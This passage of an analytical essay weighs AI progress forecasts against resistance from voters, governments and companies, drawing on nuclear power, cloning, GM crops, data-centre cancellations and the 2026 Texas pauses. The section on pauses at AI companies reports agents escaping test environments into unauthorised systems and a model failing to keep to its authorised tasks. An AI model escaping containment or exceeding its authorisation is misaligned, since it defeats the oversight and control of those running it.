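The forecasts are for different events as well as different dates. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a system has to pass a two-hour conversation test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. An AI could do all of that and still be worse at its work than a good lawyer or accountant, so the 18-year gap between the 2032 and 2050 forecasts isn't entirely due to disagreement about the speed of progress.

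METR's result from Anthropic is relevant to the forecasting question in its pilot study but doesn't settle it. METR found a nearly twofold acceleration, short of threefold, and measured it at one company using test scores rather than effective compute. The result also came three years before the deadline. Even so, anyone who put the probability at 8 per cent in 2025 has good reason to raise it.

People who expect slow progress usually point to slower growth in computing power, to research tasks that AI can't do, and to the gap between test scores and useful work. The recent pace may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of the computing power for training. Raising that share from 1 to 50 per cent multiplies the computing power used for reinforcement learning by fifty, on top of any growth in the total, but developers can do that only once. If that increase shortened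 the doubling time, the doubling time should lengthen again by about the end of 2027.

Suppose the time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three months of work, about 500 hours, around October 2027. If the doubling time goes back to seven months, the time horizon will be only about 145 hours in October 2027 and won't reach 500 hours until October 2028. To tell these two trends apart, METR would need plenty of tasks that take people several weeks.

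Some forecasts will be settled sooner. If no model has beaten Astra's 166 by 1 January 2027, the record will be just below Epoch's 90 per cent range. OpenAI and Google have both released new models since Astra, so one may already have beaten it. *AI 2027* gives a date for automated programming, and Metaculus publishes the rules it will use to decide each question. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is less definite, because it depends on whether most of a panel agree that such an AI exists.

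Marcus gave no threshold in 2022 but has since agreed to one. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AI can do eight, Marcus will pay $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will pay $20,000.

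## Political and social resistance

Marcus and Brundage can only wait for the result of their bet, but voters and governments could change it. If enough people believe a forecast that AI will soon do most research, they may slow the work enough to make the forecast wrong, even if it was reasonable at the time. A forecast can also speed up the work, since a government that expects a rival to build superhuman AI by 2030 may spend more to get there first. Physical limits, such as the heat a chip gives off, aren't affected by forecasts.

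A ban lasts only as long as enough people support it, and an election or a war can end it quickly. Resistance is therefore more likely to delay progress than to stop it, unless each generation chooses to keep resisting. Chalmers thought a lack of will, which he called a motivational defeater, was the most likely obstacle. Nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified crops all met strong resistance, though cost and technical problems also held some of them back.

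### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors up to 1978 and later cancelled roughly half of them. Orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had expected, and reactors cost far more than planned. These two problems explain much of the early collapse in orders.

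Opposition made nuclear plants even more expensive, because regulators tightened safety rules while plants were half built. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in US nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that rise came from new rules and some from poor management, and the two are hard to separate.

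In a few cases, political opposition clearly stopped nuclear plants from opening or shut them down. Austrian voters rejected a finished reactor at Zwentendorf in 1978, by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, and it never ran. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant never entered commercial service. Germany closed its last three working reactors in 2023 under a law it passed after the Fukushima accident. In Finland, by contrast, parliament approved a new reactor in 2002, but construction problems made it 14 years late.

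Reactor construction also moved to other countries. France built more than 50 reactors while American orders stopped, and China now has more under construction than any other country. In 2024 the world's reactors produced about as much electricity as in 2006, the previous record year, but their share of the total had fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 9 per cent. A few countries stopped using nuclear power, and its worldwide growth stalled for about two decades. Some of this is now reversing. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner plans to restart.

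### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning means producing a baby who is a genetic copy of an existing person. It became a public issue in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United States has no federal ban, but Gallup found in 2001 that nearly nine in ten Americans thought human cloning was morally wrong.

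Human cloning is so far an example of resistance stopping a technology. Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence. The work doesn't seem to have moved to countries with weaker laws either.

Along with law and public opinion, the medical risks and small benefits of human cloning did much to hold it back. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Researchers in Shanghai who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Trying this with women would cause many miscarriages and perhaps the births of very sick children. Human cloning also offers little benefit, because infertile couples have other options and a country without clones doesn't fall behind in trade or war.

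The ban on cloning might not have held if cloning were easier. Gene editing is much easier, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, although Chinese rules forbade this. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops widely in 1996. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled against the delay, but the ruling changed little. Since 2015 an EU law has let each country ban GM farming, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

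The immediate cause of this was law, which followed public opinion. Supermarkets also followed public opinion when they removed GM ingredients from their own products. Cost doesn't explain it, since Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that GM crops had raised farmers' profits by an average of 68 per cent.

Resistance to GM crops has delayed their use in European farming by nearly 30 years, while the technology has spread elsewhere. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because too few Europeans accepted its products. Farmers worldwide now grow GM crops on more than 200 million hectares, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its animals. The delay in Europe may be partly ending, since EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules for many gene-edited crops.

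Human cloning stopped because almost everyone opposed it and hardly anyone wanted it. Nuclear power and GM crops had opponents in some countries and eager customers in others, so they moved to the countries that wanted them. AI has eager customers almost everywhere, so the cloning ban is a poor guide to what would happen if one country tried to stop AI.

### Data centres

Opponents of AI have so far had their clearest successes against data centres. Local opposition stopped six US data-centre projects in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it stopped more than 20 in the first three months of 2026.

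Dollar totals for blocked, delayed or cancelled data center projects vary by source. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same group's figures for the next quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, cites an estimate by the firm Relae that is half the figure in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

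| Period | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Lichtenberg | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap News | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |

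Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally rejected seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap News says that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled, and that opponents are now fighting projects worth roughly $1 trillion.

In May, Lichtenberg estimated that blocked projects amounted to 8 to 20 per cent of the big technology companies' annual capital spending. By October, Heatmap News had counted $260 billion in blocked projects, about a third of the $800 billion it expects the companies to spend this year. If the world's AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, blocking a fifth of all new capacity would reduce that to 2.2-fold, assuming none of it was built elsewhere. A year's normal growth would then take about two months longer. Blocking a third would reduce growth to twofold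 a year, so a year's normal growth would take nearly four months longer, and three years' growth about a year longer.

The real delay is probably shorter, because companies can build elsewhere and some cancelled projects might never have gone ahead. Local votes don't always stop projects either. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later.

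But building elsewhere gets harder as resistance spreads. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), more than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned data centres or paused their construction. In July, New York became the first state with a moratorium when its governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports a freeze in Scotland on planning permission for the largest data centres. South Korean officials said in July that new sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

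### The Texas pauses

Texas matters more than most states because so many companies want to build data centres there. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its review of large power users (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT also stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott paused environmental permits.

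The permit pause ended on 16 November, after eight weeks. One of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But as of 28 November, nearly four months after the grid pause began, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign that it had ended. A data centre with a permit can't run on grid power until ERCOT connects it.

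The outcome now depends partly on Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She beat Abbott on 3 November after promising to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The pause is smaller than the size of the queue suggests. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, its top tier held only 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts. Even that is more than twice what Epoch AI expected to be available for AI in the whole country in 2030, so companies would probably never have built much of it. A long pause could still hurt the projects they would have built.

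### Harm and unfamiliarity

Most objections to data centres are about specific harms. Water use was the most common complaint in 2025, followed by energy use and electricity prices, according to Gizmodo. Other people object to noise, or to tax breaks that leave residents paying for new infrastructure. These harms have identifiable causes and can often be measured, so companies and governments can address them. In July, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

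Opposition to data centres has grown as they have become more common, so fear of the unfamiliar doesn't explain it well. In an August poll reported by Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, they were roughly evenly split. News coverage and organised campaigns probably contributed to the rise. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March, according to Fortune (2026).

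A better test would compare towns where data centres pay their full costs with towns where they don't. If opposition is just as strong in both, electricity bills aren't the main reason for it.

Opposition to GM food looks different, because safety studies could not change the minds of many opponents if they mean what they say. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 70 per cent of Europeans agreed that GM food was fundamentally unnatural. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans for a 2016 paper and found that 64 per cent opposed it. Seven in ten of those opponents said that governments should prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits.

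Fear of something new can also fade quickly. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought creating babies by in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. In 1978, after the first such baby was born healthy, more than half said they would use it if they couldn't have children otherwise.

Opinion about AI itself is mixed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and the most common reason they gave was that it would weaken people's skills and relationships. This harm is specific but hard to measure or compensate.

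If millions of people share a vague fear of a technology and vote accordingly, they can stall progress even if they can't say what is wrong with the technology. Forecasters can measure this resistance by using polls and counting bans, so they can specify how it obstructs progress, how much and when. Without such political effects, a vague fear is a poor reason to predict that progress will stall.

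### Pauses at AI companies

Some resistance came from the AI companies themselves. The pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents got out of restricted test environments and into systems they had no permission to use.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
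| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |

OpenAI's September pause in training frontier models had a condition for ending. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its monitoring and resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A pause like this lasts as long as the repairs take, so it could last much longer if the company found a problem it couldn't fix and kept to its condition.

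The two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. Even if OpenAI had made no progress on those days, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be only about 15 per cent shorter. The shelved release may affect customers more than research, because a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell. But the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, which would also be a reason to restrict its use inside the company.

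Outsiders couldn't easily follow OpenAI's pause in training. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company restarted training on 1 October but announced it only on 23 October. A rival that had paused in solidarity would have spent those three weeks waiting for OpenAI to resume when it already had.

### New laws

None of the main new laws limits how fast AI companies may improve their models. California's law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly cover safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents. In July the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. Europe's rules may slow its adoption of AI, but the postponement favours the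 companies.

The US government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On the same day, he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but have not agreed to any limits.

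Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI becomes able to do all AI research, politics and regulation could substantially slow its deployment. But such rules, like slow adoption, may have little effect on the research itself.

### Will competition win?

One argument that people will deliberately slow progress is that attitudes have changed quickly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Local opponents from both parties have stopped projects that some of the world's richest companies wanted. A serious accident could turn this resistance into support for a national ban, which would require enough votes but no discovery or new technology.

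Those who expect competition to overcome political and social resistance can point to Anthropic. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its promise to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Customers can switch to a rival as soon as it has a better model, and a lot of money is at stake. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year by the end of July. Governments worry about military power as well as money, and neither the United States nor China wants to fall behind.

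Both sides often treat the race as if its rewards were fixed. Suppose each of two governments scores the possible results as 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 0 if it slows down alone, and 4 if it races alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other government does, so an agreement to slow down would need penalties strong enough to change the scores.

Now suppose racing alone scores only 2, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Slowing down is then the better choice if the other government is more than 50% likely to slow down too. Inspections might be enough here, because they give each side a reason to trust the other. So people who think superhuman AI would be very hard to control have some reason to expect an agreement, if governments come to share their view. Those who think the winner would simply gain power have good reason to expect a race.

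The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other, and together they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

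AI would probably be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply and cooling, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or doing AI research. That matters most for a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to fund ways of checking compliance before the need arises. They also suggest considering limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. But they warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite, and that delay also does harm, such as postponing medical cures.

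Slowing down doesn't automatically make the world safer, either. If only the most careful companies pause, the least careful ones catch up.

### What would count

The pauses so far have lasted days or weeks. To delay progress by years, all the leading American and Chinese developers would have to stop for well over a year. The delay might still be shorter than the pause, because chip factories would keep running and the first training runs afterwards could be larger. If pauses at single companies keep ending within a month or two while their rivals keep training, they do not obstruct progress.

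The 16 cancelled data-centre projects that Relae counted are few enough to trace one by one. If most of the lost capacity opens in another state or country within two years, local opposition will only have moved it. If it doesn't, and the computing power in use worldwide grows much more slowly than 2.5-fold a year while finished chips sit in storage, local opposition has become a bottleneck, perhaps along with a shortage of electricity. The grid pause in Texas will provide some evidence sooner, since ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December and the new governor can show in January whether she meant what she said.

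An agreement between governments would be much stronger evidence that they can slow progress if it were binding, covered both the United States and China, and gave inspectors access to the largest data centres. People who think competition will always prevent a slowdown should be ready to change their minds if both countries keep to such an agreement for two years and neither trains a larger model. Those who expect deliberate slowing should become less confident if the leading companies are all training again a month after another serious accident.
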